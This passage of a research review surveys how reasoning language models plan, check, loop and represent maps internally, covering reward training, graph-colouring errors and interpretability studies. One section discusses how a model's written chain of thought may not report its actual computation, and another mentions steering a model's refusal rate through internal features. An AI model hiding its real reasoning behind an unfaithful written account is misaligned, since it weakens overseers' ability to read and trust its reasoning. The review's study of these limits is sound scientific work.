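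In tests by Corrêa and colleagues, GPT-5 solved 205 competition tasks and once produced a valid elevator plan of 1,729 steps. The 8-puzzle results probably differ because the length of a plan is a poor measure of how hard it is to find. An elevator can serve passengers one after another by the same routine. In the 8-puzzle, moving one tile into place often displaces another, so a solver has to look several moves ahead and accept temporary setbacks. Sokoban is the competition domain most like the 8-puzzle, and GPT-5 solved 15 of its 45 tasks with the original names and 7 with random ones.

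## What the written reasoning of models shows about search, checking and memory

A puzzle checker evaluates only the moves in an answer, so a failed puzzle does not show whether the model lost track of the board, searched badly or gave up too early. Reasoning models also write a chain of thought, which some developers let users read. Researchers can use it to see which options a model tried, whether it checked them and what it did after a mistake. Most of these behaviors became common only with reasoning training.

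### How reward favours some chains of thought

DeepSeek-R1 is the best-documented case. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) describes how the researchers first trained an experimental version called R1-Zero. They started from a model that had learned to predict text and gave it no worked solutions to imitate. The prompt required reasoning before the answer but gave no instructions on how to reason.

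In each training step, the model answered 32 questions 16 times each, with enough randomness to make the attempts differ. A program gave each attempt one reward for a correct final answer and another for the required format. It then compared the total reward r of each attempt with the rewards of the other attempts at the same question:

A = (r − mean of the 16 rewards) / standard deviation of the 16 rewards.

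Suppose all 16 attempts have the right format and 4 have the right answer. The format reward is the same for all of them, so it cancels out. The rewards for correctness have a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43, so A is about 1.73 for the correct attempts and −0.58 for the others. The training procedure raises or lowers the probability of an attempt's tokens according to A, within limits that keep each update small. If all 16 attempts receive the same reward, A is zero, so the model learns only from questions that it answers correctly on some attempts and incorrectly on others.

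Every token in an attempt has the same A, so an update reinforces the whole of a correct attempt, including a wrong turn, the check that caught it and any pointless remarks in between. Over many questions, checking becomes more common if attempts with checks succeed more often than attempts without them, even if nobody labels the checks as useful. A useless habit can also survive if it often appears in correct attempts.

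R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for high-school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent during training. Its answers also grew much longer, and both accuracy and length jumped when the researchers doubled the maximum length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens. Guo and colleagues report that the model began to reconsider its steps and explore alternatives, and that at one point its use of the word "wait" rose suddenly. They call this an "aha moment". In their published example, however, after writing "wait" the model squares the same equation it had squared at the start. Although the word usually signals a check, it is weak evidence that the model has found anything.

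The released R1 is also harder to interpret than R1-Zero. Before R1's reinforcement learning, Guo and colleagues trained it on thousands of examples of reasoning in a conversational, human-like style, so some of what sounds human in its chains of thought may be imitation.

### Four behaviours and the prefrontal cortex

Reward can reinforce only what a model already does at least occasionally. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) tested how much this matters by giving the same reinforcement learning to two small models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, each with about three billion parameters. The models played Countdown, a game of combining given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. For example, a player given 25, 30, 3 and 4 can reach 32 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

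Both models started with similarly low scores. After 250 training steps, Qwen solved about 60 per cent of the problems and Llama about 30 per cent. Gandhi and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to look for four behaviours in the chains of thought, and found that Qwen already used all four more often than Llama before training. They compare these behaviours with the habits of expert problem solvers. Each also resembles a function that neuroscientists attribute to the prefrontal cortex and neighbouring frontal areas.

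| Behaviour | Example in Countdown | Related function in the brain |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Work out a result and note that it is too high | Detecting errors and conflicts |
| Backtracking | Give up on a combination that cannot reach the target | Dropping a rule after negative feedback, as in card sorting |
| Setting subgoals | First make 8, then multiply it by 4 | Pursuing an intermediate aim without losing the main one |
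| Backward chaining | 32 is 8 × 4, so look for a way to make 8 | Letting the goal guide earlier choices |

The match is weakest for backward chaining, which is a specific strategy rather than a general function of control. Similar behaviour also does not imply a similar mechanism, as Da Pelo and colleagues argued about models that imitate human choices.

Gandhi and colleagues tested whether the behaviours caused the difference in learning. They briefly trained Llama on Countdown solutions, written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, that displayed the behaviours, and then repeated the reinforcement learning. Llama now improved about as much as Qwen. It improved just as much when every sample solution ended in a wrong answer, as long as the solutions contained the behaviours. But when the samples were empty or contained only meaningless filler of the same length, Llama stayed at about 30 to 35 per cent.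 Llama evidently needed examples of checking and revising, not just extra text. The later reinforcement learning still rewarded only correct solutions, so the result with wrong answers does not show that correctness is irrelevant.

When the samples contained all four behaviours, reinforcement learning strengthened verification and backtracking but weakened subgoal setting and backward chaining. This makes sense for Countdown, where a solver can get far by trying combinations and rejecting the bad ones. Subgoals may be more useful in longer problems. Late in training, Qwen stopped writing remarks such as "too high" and tried one combination after another until one worked. A count of verbal checks would fall at this point even though the model was still rejecting wrong results.

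The evidence that these behaviours cause improvement is good, but it comes from two small models and mostly from one game. The Decoder's *New study maps how AI models think* describes an analysis of 171,485 chains of thought from 17 models, alongside 54 recordings of people thinking aloud. On problems without a definite answer, such as moral dilemmas or the design of a health-care reform, the models mostly proceeded step by step from the given facts, while people more often commented on their own progress and changed strategy. Instructions that prescribed a good structure improved the stronger models considerably on such tasks, but made some weaker models worse. The human sample is small, and people asked to think aloud may comment on their thinking more than they otherwise would. The difference is still plausible, because rewarding reasoning models for checkable answers gives them little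 practice on problems without such answers.

### Invented edges in graph colouring

In the CogEval tests, GPT-4 invented connections that were not in the prompt. *Reasoning Large Language Model Errors Arise from Hallucinating Critical Problem Features* (Heyman and Zylberberg, 2025) reports the same error, edge hallucination, in reasoning models. The task was graph colouring, which means giving each vertex (node) of a graph one of a fixed number of colours so that no two connected vertices share a colour. The main set had 500 graphs with eight vertices and four colours, 306 of which had a valid colouring. The models answered each problem five times in mathematical terms and five times as a story about friends who don't want to wear the same colour of shirt.

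In almost every model, most errors were false claims that a colourable graph could not be coloured. An invented edge can produce this error even if the later reasoning is sound. Suppose five vertices have nine of the ten possible edges between them. Four colours are enough, because the one unconnected pair can share a colour. If a model adds the tenth edge, all five vertices need different colours, and it correctly deduces from this false premise that four colours are not enough.

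Heyman and Zylberberg searched the models' text for invented edges and checked by computer whether those edges would have made the graph uncolourable. In the mathematical wording, DeepSeek-R1 gave 39 false "impossible" answers, and 33 of them would have been right if the invented edges had existed. For Gemini 2.5 Pro in the friends wording, the figure was 15 of 16. For Grok 3 Mini at low effort in the mathematical wording, it was only 17 of 143, so that model must usually have gone wrong in other ways. The search probably missed some invented edges, so these figures are approximate lower bounds.

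An invented edge in the text might be a symptom of an error rather than its cause, so Heyman and Zylberberg also ran a test that relied only on final answers. They had noticed that the models most often invented an edge between the two highest-numbered vertices, 6 and 7, so they built colourable graphs that lacked this edge and would become uncolourable if it were added. Most models made more errors on these graphs than on other colourable graphs with the same number of edges. These graphs may also have been more vulnerable to other invented edges. Testing the same graphs with their vertices renumbered would have ruled this out, but the result is still good evidence that invented edges cause errors.

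The same experiments weakened an explanation based on poor search. In an earlier paper, Heyman and Zylberberg had found that o1-mini and R1 failed more often on graphs that are hard to colour without revising earlier choices, and they concluded that the models explored the possibilities badly. But when they compared graphs with the same number of edges, the models made fewer errors on the supposedly harder graphs. Heyman and Zylberberg withdrew the explanation and now suspect that the models confuse information in the prompt with less reliable statements in their own reasoning.

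Raising the reasoning effort setting, which lets a model think for longer, sharply reduced the errors. At high effort, o3-mini made no errors in 2,500 answers in the mathematical wording and two in the friends wording. Errors returned on graphs with 12 vertices and six colours, though at no more than a few per cent. Many answers also contained an invented edge but did not end in a false "impossible", and in some of these the model corrected the mistake. Checking can therefore compensate for an unreliable record of the problem. Since the correct list of edges stayed in the prompt, the remaining errors look more like failures to consult the right information than limits on memory capacity.

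### Unsystematic search

Other failures do involve search. *Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers* (Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli, 2025) calls a search systematic if every step obeys the rules of the problem, the search reaches a solution, and no step is superfluous. Exploring a dead end is not superfluous the first time, because it rules something out, but exploring it again is.

They use a simple model to show why a slightly careless search can look reliable on small problems. Take a tree of choices with depth d, two branches at each choice and m solutions among its endpoints. At each choice, the searcher overlooks one branch, and everything beyond it, with probability 1 − q. If the routes to different solutions are treated as independent, the probability of finding at least one solution is

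P = 1 − (1 − q^(d−1))^m.

With q = 0.95 and five solutions, P is above 99.9 per cent at a depth of 5, about 91 per cent at a depth of 20 and about 34 per cent at a depth of 50. The carelessness would therefore hardly show on a benchmark of shallow problems with several solutions each.

Lu and colleagues then examined chains of thought on eight tasks with standard solution procedures. They told the models to write their steps in a fixed notation so that a program could compare the steps with a correct search. In one task, a player combines four numbers to make 24. For 12, 13, 2 and 8, a solution is 8 × (2 + 13 − 12). One model repeatedly tried 12 + 13 − 8 + 2, which makes 19. Another repeated the same few ideas 90 times until it ran out of tokens. Models also skipped parts of the search, returned to the wrong point after a dead end, and continued with an outdated version of the problem.

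Lu and colleagues suggest that the models lack a record of visited states and a stack, the list that a search program uses to return to its last open choice. This conjecture would explain the errors. However, a chain of thought contains everything the model has written, so in principle the model has a record but fails to use it. The fixed notation may also have made the models search worse than they would in their own words. The standard is strict too, since few people would solve a puzzle without ever repeating themselves. The errors are still informative because ordinary search programs need very little extra machinery to avoid them.

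Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't*, measured the look-ahead of route problems, which is the number of rounds of breadth-first search needed to tell which first step leads to the goal. On the hard part of an older benchmark, o3-mini found a correct path 99 per cent of the time, R1 96 per cent and GPT-4o 75 per cent. But the graphs in that benchmark have so many connections that their average look-ahead is below two. On new graphs with look-aheads from 2 to 800, the reasoning models' accuracy fell abruptly once the look-ahead was large enough.

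Accuracy also fell steeply with length when the graph was an unbranched chain, which a solver can follow link by link without searching. Some of the failures on deep graphs must therefore come from losing track of the current position, so a low score on a deep search problem does not by itself show that a model searched badly.

### Why reasoning models loop

Loops are the most obvious breakdown in written reasoning. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025, presented at ICML 2026), Pipis, Garg and colleagues gave AIME math problems to several open reasoning models. They counted an answer as looping if any sequence of 30 tokens appeared at least 20 times. Every model looped at low temperature, a setting at which a model nearly always picks the most probable next token.

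How often a model looped depended heavily on its size and training. At low temperature, a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen trained on R1's answers looped in 76 per cent of its attempts, and a 32-billion-parameter version looped in 37 per cent. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30 per cent, but QwQ-32B, whose answers it had learned to imitate, looped in 4 per cent. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped more on hard problems (51 per cent) than on easy ones (13 per cent). A model that imitated its teacher perfectly would loop no more often than the teacher, so Pipis and colleagues conclude that imperfect learning is a key cause of looping.

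They describe two ways in which imperfect learning can produce loops. In the first, the model must choose between a step that is hard to learn and one that is easy. Suppose a student model is trained on a teacher's examples, which make progress 70 per cent of the time and go back to the start 30 per cent of the time. Progress means choosing the right one of five branches, but the student has not learned to tell them apart. It does best in training by dividing the 70 per cent equally among the branches, which gives each a probability of 14 per cent. Going back, at 30 per cent, is now the most probable single action, so at temperature 0 the student goes back every time, although its teacher usually moved forward.

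Pipis and colleagues trained small transformers on graphs with five branches. The networks had enough capacity to represent the correct solution but did not learn it in training. Similarly, in a real chain of thought, OpenThinker3-1.5B kept restating how a two-letter word is formed instead of continuing with the problem. Continuing from the same point in the text, QwQ-32B made progress without looping.

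The second kind of loop can occur without a hard step. When several actions are equally good, small errors in learning make a model slightly more likely to choose one of them, and it tends to choose the same one when a similar choice comes up later. In one real example, the model made a mistake about divisibility by 11, reached a contradiction, started again and repeated the mistake several times. This behavior resembles the perseverative errors that patients make in card sorting.

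Raising the temperature breaks most loops because the model sometimes picks a less probable action. But the small models' answers were still much longer than their teacher's, so the randomness got them out of loops without helping them learn which step to take. Loops are poor evidence that transformers cannot control a search, since a larger transformer often continues where a smaller one gets stuck. However, Pipis and colleagues describe the tendency to repeat the same errors as a bias of transformers themselves, so the architecture may also contribute.

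### Thinking time in people and models

*The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, by Andrea Gregor de Varda, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues, compares the length of a model's chain of thought with the time people took over the same problems. The researchers counted tokens instead of measuring the model's running time, which depends on the hardware. According to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*, the published study covered seven types of problem. Within each type, problems that took people longer also took the models more tokens. The types also ranked similarly for both. Arithmetic took people the least time and models the fewest tokens, while the ARC challenge, a set of puzzles about transforming coloured grids, took the most of each.

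This regularity is real, and nobody trained the models to show it, but it reveals little about how they reach their answers. Two different methods can require similar amounts of work because both do more when a problem has more parts. For example, a person adding numbers on paper and one using an abacus both take longer over longer numbers. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) reports a similar pattern for content moderation decisions and also notes that such correlations do not establish a connection between the underlying algorithms.

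Reading time also complicates comparisons between people's response times and the number of tokens models use to reason. In *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026), people chose between explanations for an observation, and text length alone correlated at 0.67 with their response times. With length statistically controlled, response times were still clearly related to the number of reasoning tokens used by the open model GPT-OSS-120B. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) tested judgements about invented words. OpenAI's o4-mini used more tokens on items that took people longer, but the results did not support a general match between models and people. The similarity may therefore depend on both solving the task in explicit steps.

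*Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) reports that models spend more tokens on the problems they get wrong, while people spend less time on the problems they get wrong. A person may decide that a problem is not worth more effort, which is a form of control. *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation* (Russek, Acosta‐Kane and colleagues, 2025) found, across more than 12 million games, that players thought longer in positions where further thought was more likely to improve the move, and that stronger players did so more consistently. A comparable test for language models would measure whether they write more where more writing improves the answer. Longer reasoning on harder problems does not show this, because a model stuck in a loop also writes a lot.

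Jensen and colleagues built a planning network that allows a closer comparison. They made the network follow each person's actual moves through the maze and computed how likely it was to run a rollout at each point. Because they had built the rollouts themselves, they knew that the network's extra time went into simulating moves. A language model's chain of thought may be long because of search, checking, repetition or a wordy style, and its length doesn't show which.

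### Whether the text reports the computation

A model's written reasoning may not report the computation that produced its answer, which weakens all the evidence drawn from such text. Heyman and Zylberberg acknowledge this, citing work by Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic. De Varda told MIT News that chains of thought often contain errors or nonsense even when the final answer is right, and he thinks the actual computation probably happens in an abstract form inside the network. Some developers also hide the chain of thought, so for models such as o3-mini, outside researchers can read only the explanation that accompanies the answer.

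Models can sometimes solve problems without written reasoning. *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) reports tests on formal proofs, which a program can check. At the first attempt, a model proved 34.8 per cent of the theorems in one collection with written reasoning and 36.4 per cent without it. Across all the attempts it was allowed, the model used about a quarter as many tokens when it skipped the reasoning. This result does not carry over to problems where every step depends on the one before, but it shows that a model may write a long chain of thought without needing most of it.

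A chain of thought can also affect the answer without accurately describing the model's computation. Once an invented edge is in the text, it can cause errors in later steps, regardless of how it got there. A missing check is harder to interpret because the model may have checked without writing it down, as Qwen apparently did late in its training.

In the most reliable studies, researchers therefore did more than read the text. Gandhi and colleagues changed the sample solutions and measured how much the model learned. Heyman and Zylberberg predicted final answers on new graphs, and Pipis and colleagues had a second model continue from the same text. Comparing token counts with human times requires fewer assumptions about the text than interpreting its content, because only the length matters. De Varda and colleagues make this argument in a reply to one of their critics, cited in *Effort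 as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026). That paper also reports that changing a model's effort setting did not change how well its token counts matched human times, which suggests that the match depends more on differences between the problems than on how much a model writes overall.

### Support for the diagnosis or evidence against the remedy

On one reading, these findings support the neuroscientists' diagnosis that language models lacked control. GPT-4 could state the rules of a puzzle and then break them, a failure of coordination like that of the patient making coffee. Reasoning training then made models check, backtrack and use earlier results more often, and their performance on planning tasks rose steeply. The best evidence is the experiment with filler text, in which Llama improved only with samples that contained controlled reasoning. If it had just needed more computation, any long sample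 should have helped. The remaining failures also fit this reading, since revisiting dead ends, repeating a refuted step and relying on an outdated state are all lapses of control. The success of reward-based training is also consistent with the emphasis Russin, O'Reilly and Bengio placed on reinforcement learning.

On the other reading, the same findings count against the proposed remedy of adding components modelled on the brain. Guo and colleagues added no controller, separate memory or planning module to the network, and rewarded R1-Zero only for correct answers in the right format. Gandhi and colleagues produced the crucial behaviours in Llama by changing only its training text. The chain of thought does serve as a kind of working memory, but it was not a new component. GPT-4 could write one too, and the later models just used it better. If training can turn an ordinary transformer into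 a system that checks and revises its plans, a dedicated module may be a useful shortcut but is not required.

The two readings are compatible, because the diagnosis could be right even if the proposed treatment is unnecessary, but each has a weakness. The diagnosis cannot be refuted if every success counts as control gained and every failure as control still missing, so its defenders need a measure of control that does not depend on the planning score. Gandhi and colleagues nearly provide one, because they counted the behaviours before training and used them to explain which model would improve. The case against the treatment depends on training continuing to reduce the remaining errors. This is supported by the findings that larger models loop less and that more effort nearly eliminated the colouring errors on small graphs. However, errors returned on larger graphs and models failed abruptly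 at greater look-aheads, so some form of explicit record might still help.

Written reasoning also provides much more evidence about control than about maps. A model that invents an edge, then notices and corrects the error, has shown good control, even though its record of the graph was faulty. It is as hard to tell from the model's text whether it has an internal map as it was from the lists of connections that models produced in CogEval.

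## Measurements inside the network: maps and look-ahead

Researchers who can run a model on their own computers can record the numbers it computes and change them while it runs, so they do not have to infer its internal map from its text. A transformer holds one list of numbers, or vector, for each token at each layer. Researchers have examined and altered these vectors to test whether they represent how places or people are connected, and whether the network uses that information when it produces its next word.

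### Decoding and intervention

Decoding means predicting a fact about the input from the network's vectors. Suppose a network reads lists of turns through a city. Researchers record its vectors at many points on many routes, note the true location each time, and train a small program called a probe to predict the location from the vector. A linear probe computes a score for each location using Wh + b, where h is the vector and W and b are learned in training, and chooses the location with the highest score. If the probe works on new routes, the vectors contain the location in a form the probe can extract.

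A probe may recover the location even if the network doesn't use it, because the information could be a by-product that has no effect on the output. A complicated probe might also work out the location itself from a stored list of turns, as a person with a street map could. Researchers can get around both problems by changing the vector so that it represents a different location, letting the network continue, and checking whether its next turn suits the new location. They also need a control, such as an equally large change in a random direction, because a big enough disturbance will change almost any output.

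The best-known example of both methods is Othello-GPT. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or the board's layout. Players place black and white discs on an eight-by-eight grid and flip any of the opponent's discs that they trap between two of their own. A probe could read the contents of each square from the network's vectors. When the researchers altered the vectors to represent a different position, the network's predictions mostly shifted to moves that were legal in that position. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that a linear probe can read the board if it labels each disc as the current player's or the opponent's, instead of as black or white.

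Othello-GPT therefore had a usable representation of the board that nobody had built in, but it was not planning to win. The network in the later study learned from games of randomly chosen legal moves, so nothing in its training favored good moves.

### A street map learned from taxi rides

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, argued that a network can pass the usual tests without having a coherent map. They trained transformers on routes between the pickup and drop-off points of Manhattan taxi rides, using a street network of 4,580 intersections. Each example gave an origin, a destination and the compass direction of every move between them. One network learned from shortest paths, a second from shortest paths on maps with slightly altered street lengths, and a third from random walks. On new pairs of origin and destination, the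 first network found the true shortest path 97 per cent of the time.

Making legal moves is weak evidence that a model has a map of the board. In one variant of Connect-4, players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 spaces high, until the board is full. A program that always treats all seven columns as open uses no information about the position, yet its next move is legal in more than 99 per cent of positions.

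Vafa and colleagues therefore compared longer continuations. If two routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, the same continuations are possible after both. The compression score measures how well a network's output matches this rule. If two routes lead to different situations, some continuations should be possible after only one of them. Distinction recall is the share of these continuations that the network gets right. A perfect map would score 1 on both measures.

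| Training routes | Legal next moves | Current intersection decoded | Compression | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | nearly 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Altered shortest paths | nearly 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | nearly 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Detours exposed the weakness. When Vafa and colleagues replaced 1 per cent of the shortest-path network's moves with the legal move it rated lowest, the share of valid rides fell from 99 to 66 per cent. With 10 per cent of moves replaced, it fell to 6 per cent. The random-walk network still completed 51 per cent of rides validly when three quarters of its moves were detours. But the street map implied by its routes had streets with impossible orientations and roads that passed over other roads. As a control, they added random errors to correct routes at the network's error rate, and the resulting map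 was much closer to the real Manhattan.

They found a similar gap in ordinary language models. GPT-4 solved every fully specified seating puzzle for three people but scored 0.21 on compression. When two descriptions left the same arrangements possible, it often allowed different further statements after each. Of the two versions of Othello-GPT they tested, the one trained on random games did well on both measures and the one trained on championship games did badly. The amount of data may partly explain this, since *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) lists about 24 million synthetic games but only 132,588 championship games in the two datasets it uses.

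### Why the taxi network got lost

A bad route can result from a wrong map or from losing track of one's position on a correct map, and the reconstructed street map could not show which had happened. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) therefore examined the vectors of the same random-walk network in *World Modeling in Transformers*. From the vectors at its best layer, they could identify the current intersection with at least 90 per cent accuracy for 99.6 per cent of intersections.

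They then tested whether the network used this information by "teleporting" the taxi. They chose two intersections that were each one move from the destination but required different moves to reach it. After the taxi arrived at the first, they subtracted that intersection's pattern from the vector and added the pattern of the second. In 93 per cent of 200 cases, the network then made the move that was correct from the second intersection. Patterns of randomly chosen intersections produced that move in 8 per cent of cases, and the network never made it when the vector was left unchanged.

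The network also contained a map of the streets. Beckmann and colleagues inserted the pattern for an intersection, gave the network a legal move and checked which intersection's pattern grew most. For 77 per cent of streets, it was the pattern for the correct neighbouring intersection. A second mechanism, which they call a goal compass, represents the direction to the destination and favours moves that lead toward it. When they removed the compass, the network still made legal moves but rarely reached distant destinations.

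The network lost track of the taxi's location because its patterns for different intersections overlap. It represents more than 4,500 intersections in a small part of its vector space, mostly within 244 of 1,600 dimensions. The pattern for the true location is usually strong enough to dominate, but it weakens on long rides that are still far from the destination, which were very rare in training. Another intersection's pattern can then dominate, and the network may output a move that is legal there but not where the taxi is. Intersections with the same legal moves have similar patterns, so most of these mix-ups still produce a legal move.

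Beckmann and colleagues confirmed this explanation by adding the correct intersection's pattern after every move. This removed about two thirds of the failures, raising the share of rides without an illegal move from 91.5 to 97.3 per cent. Success on rides with detours rose from 63 to 72 per cent, and the compression score from 0.52 to 0.69. Losing track of location therefore explains most failures on ordinary rides but probably only some of those after detours. The compression score also fell when the researchers moved the destination further away, although the network still represented the correct intersection, so the score partly measures how hard the rest of the ride is.

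The reanalysis overturns the original conclusion about the random-walk network but supports it for the two networks that learned from shortest paths. Beckmann and colleagues could identify only 13 and 17 per cent of intersections in those two networks with the same accuracy. This is hard to reconcile with the 91 and 92 per cent that Vafa and colleagues decoded, but the Vafa team averaged over points on rides, which gives busy intersections more weight, and used a different kind of probe. Both shortest-path networks had a working goal compass. A sense of direction combined with familiar sequences of moves might be enough to produce good routes without much of a map, and would explain why a small detour was so damaging.

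### Wandering and shortest paths

The taxi networks learned a single city over millions of rides. An animal in an unfamiliar maze has to build its map from recent experience, which is closer to what a language model must do with a layout described in its prompt. Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues studied this in *Cognitive Maps in Language Models* (2025). They trained GPT-2 small, a 2019 design with 124 million parameters, on a million four-by-four grids. Every grid had new two-letter names for its squares, so the network had to work out each layout from the walk in its input.

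One network, the Foraging Model, learned to predict the next step of random walks. Another read a walk that visited every square once and then had to give the shortest path between two squares. A third began as a copy of the second and was trained further with random walks of 10 to 50 steps as input.

In the Foraging Model, the middle layers arranged the squares by their horizontal and vertical coordinates, whatever the route. Baumgartner and colleagues tested how the network used this arrangement by erasing the vectors for all past direction words at a chosen layer and having it complete a loop. For loops of 4 to 12 steps, accuracy was near zero when they erased the vectors in early layers and 100 per cent from the eighth of the twelve layers onward. By that layer, the network had evidently combined the directions into a representation of its position and no longer needed the words.

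In both shortest-path networks, accuracy recovered gradually from layer to layer, with no such jump. This suggests that they kept using the sequence of directions, which Baumgartner and colleagues call a path-dependent algorithm. The second network was perfect on walks of the kind it had been trained on and scored zero on walks of any other length. The third handled walks of 10 to 50 steps with more than 97 per cent accuracy, but averaged 42 per cent on five-by-five grids. The Foraging Model predicted legal steps on grids of that size with 98 per cent accuracy, though this is easier than finding the shortest path.

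The finding agrees with the taxi results. A plausible reason is that a random walk can go anywhere, so predicting it requires information about what lies in every direction. But Baumgartner and colleagues also scored the shortest-path networks only on the path, never on predicting the walk, so training put less pressure on them to represent the whole grid. The researchers also examined these networks' failures less thoroughly than the workings of the Foraging Model. The networks that chose routes to a goal lacked a map as clear as the one in the network that never had to choose a route.

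### Relations between three people

Small networks trained on mazes may work differently from language models trained on ordinary text. In *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026) examined 11 open-weight models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 families, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. They gave the models short problems in 14 settings, including family trees, comparisons of height or age, interactions between genes, and equalities between variables. In a typical problem, the model reads "Alice has daughter Beth. Beth has daughter Carol." and has to say who Carol's grandmother is.

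The models with roughly ten billion parameters or more reliably inferred such unstated relations in most settings. They did equally well when the researchers replaced the names with random three-letter strings, so they were not relying on associations with particular names. The models tested in CogEval had failed to chain connections, but the graphs in those tests were much larger.

Qin and colleagues ran "mosaic experiments" to find out how the models store these relations. They recorded a model's vectors for two prompts, combined parts of both into one set, and held that set fixed while the model answered a question. The model's answers show what the combined vectors represent, without a separate probe.

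In the first experiment, one prompt was about Alice, Beth and Carol. In the other, Daisy has a daughter Eve, who has a daughter Fiona. The researchers replaced all the vectors for the first occurrence of "Beth" with the corresponding vectors for "Eve". If a model stores a relation as a label on a person, Eve's vectors should carry the label "mother: Daisy", and the model should name Daisy as Eve's mother. If it stores a family structure separately and attaches names to places in it, Eve should take Beth's place and become Alice's daughter.

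The models gave Alice as Eve's mother and Carol as Eve's daughter, although the unaltered second sentence still said that Carol was Beth's. They would not have given Carol if they had represented the two sentences separately, joined only by the name "Beth". They must have represented the daughter in the first sentence and the mother in the second as one role, to which the name "Eve" was now attached. When Qin and colleagues asked for Alice's daughter, the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 divided its probability between Beth and Eve, as one would expect if both names were attached to that role. Further experiments ruled out that the model was using only the order of the words.

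### Adding a name to a role

Qin and colleagues found that a person's vectors are approximately the sum of a part for the name and a part for the role:

a(n, s) ≈ φ_name(n) + φ_sym(s).

Here a(n, s) stands for the vectors recorded when name n has role s, φ_name(n) is the part that depends on the name, and φ_sym(s) is the part that depends on the role. "Sym" is short for "symbol", the researchers' term for the abstract role.

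If the formula holds, subtraction should isolate the difference between two roles. Suppose Daisy is the grandmother in one prompt and the granddaughter in another. Then

a(Daisy, granddaughter) − a(Daisy, grandmother) ≈ φ_sym(granddaughter) − φ_sym(grandmother),

because φ_name(Daisy) appears in both terms and cancels. Call this difference δ. It no longer contains anything about Daisy, so it should work for other people too. Qin and colleagues added δ to Alice's vectors and subtracted it from Carol's. The models then answered as if Alice were the granddaughter and Carol the grandmother. This worked in most settings and models.

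The separation matters for the theory of cognitive maps because it resembles the separation between shared structure and particulars that Behrens and colleagues inferred from grid cells. It appeared in ordinary language models, whereas the mathematical equivalence between transformers and a model of the hippocampus required a modified transformer.

### Links stored in pairs

A model could represent the three-person family in two ways. It could store only the links from Alice to Beth and from Beth to Carol, and combine them to answer a question that needs both. Or it could update a position with every sentence, as an animal tracks its location while walking, so that Carol's vectors already encode that she is two generations below Alice.

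Qin and colleagues distinguished between these possibilities with two prompts that differed only in the first relation. In one, Alice has a daughter Beth, and Beth has a daughter Carol, so Alice is Carol's grandmother. In the other, Alice has a mother Beth, and Beth has a daughter Carol, so Alice and Carol are sisters. The researchers copied the vectors for the second relation and for Carol from the second prompt into the first. If the vectors stored positions, the answer would change to sisters. If they contained only the link from Beth to Carol, Alice would still be the grandmother.

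The models usually gave the answer that fits separate links, much like the model-based agent in the six-room example. The clearest exceptions were in family trees. When Qin and colleagues exchanged the two prompts, Gemma 3 answered some questions about the splice as if Carol's vectors contained the whole history, and another as if they contained only the last link. Both kinds of information may be present, and the researchers do not know what determines which one a model uses.

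### A false memory in one direction

Attention matches a query against keys to select stored items, then returns the values attached to those items. Qin and colleagues propose that answering "Who is Beth's mother?" takes three steps: use Beth's name to find her role, follow the link to the mother's role, and retrieve the name attached to that role, Alice. The last step needs Alice's name in the values. The opposite question, "Who is Alice's daughter?", starts from Alice's name, so it needs that name in the keys.

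This predicts that changing the right values would alter one answer but not the other. The researchers found a set of keys and values, about 1 per cent of the total, that was enough to answer the questions. They replaced the values that returned Alice's name with those for Daisy. The models still named Beth as Alice's daughter, but named Daisy as Beth's mother.

No consistent family tree fits both answers. The false memory is strong evidence for the proposed mechanism, because general damage to the network would be unlikely to cause such a one-sided error. It also shows that the models' answers do not come from a single representation of the family that guarantees agreement between a question and its reverse. However, the keys and values that the researchers found are not the only ones that can support correct answers, since at some points in the search those they had set aside did too.

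These experiments are the most direct evidence so far that language models build a relational map from a prompt, but the maps are tiny. Every problem had three entities and two stated relations, so a model never had to choose between branches or recognize that it had returned to an earlier place. No question required choosing an action to reach a goal. The models also did not reliably answer "Unknown" when the facts left a relation open, such as whether Alice or Carol is taller when both are taller than Beth. This error is similar to the invented connections in CogEval, but milder. Qin and colleagues measured immediate answers and switched off the thinking mode of the Qwen3 models.

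### A map of the network itself

The "map" in *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* is a classification of the network's parts. Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) grouped internal features of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 into 270 "parcels" by the kinds of text that activate them, and built similar atlases for two other models. They then labelled the parcels with functions such as fact-checking or recalling names. The study does not test whether a model represents how places or states connect, so it is not further evidence of the kind described above.

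Their results on control are more relevant. When they strengthened some parcels and weakened others, Gemma refused 98.6 per cent of the harmful requests in one collection, up from 38.3 per cent. This shows that some internal features regulate what the model does, but declining a request is very different from pursuing a goal through many steps. Sun and colleagues also used the two-step task, but only to improve a mathematical model of human decisions, so that result is not evidence about whether Gemma plans. They deny that their parcels are equivalent to brain areas.

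### Choosing a rhyme in advance

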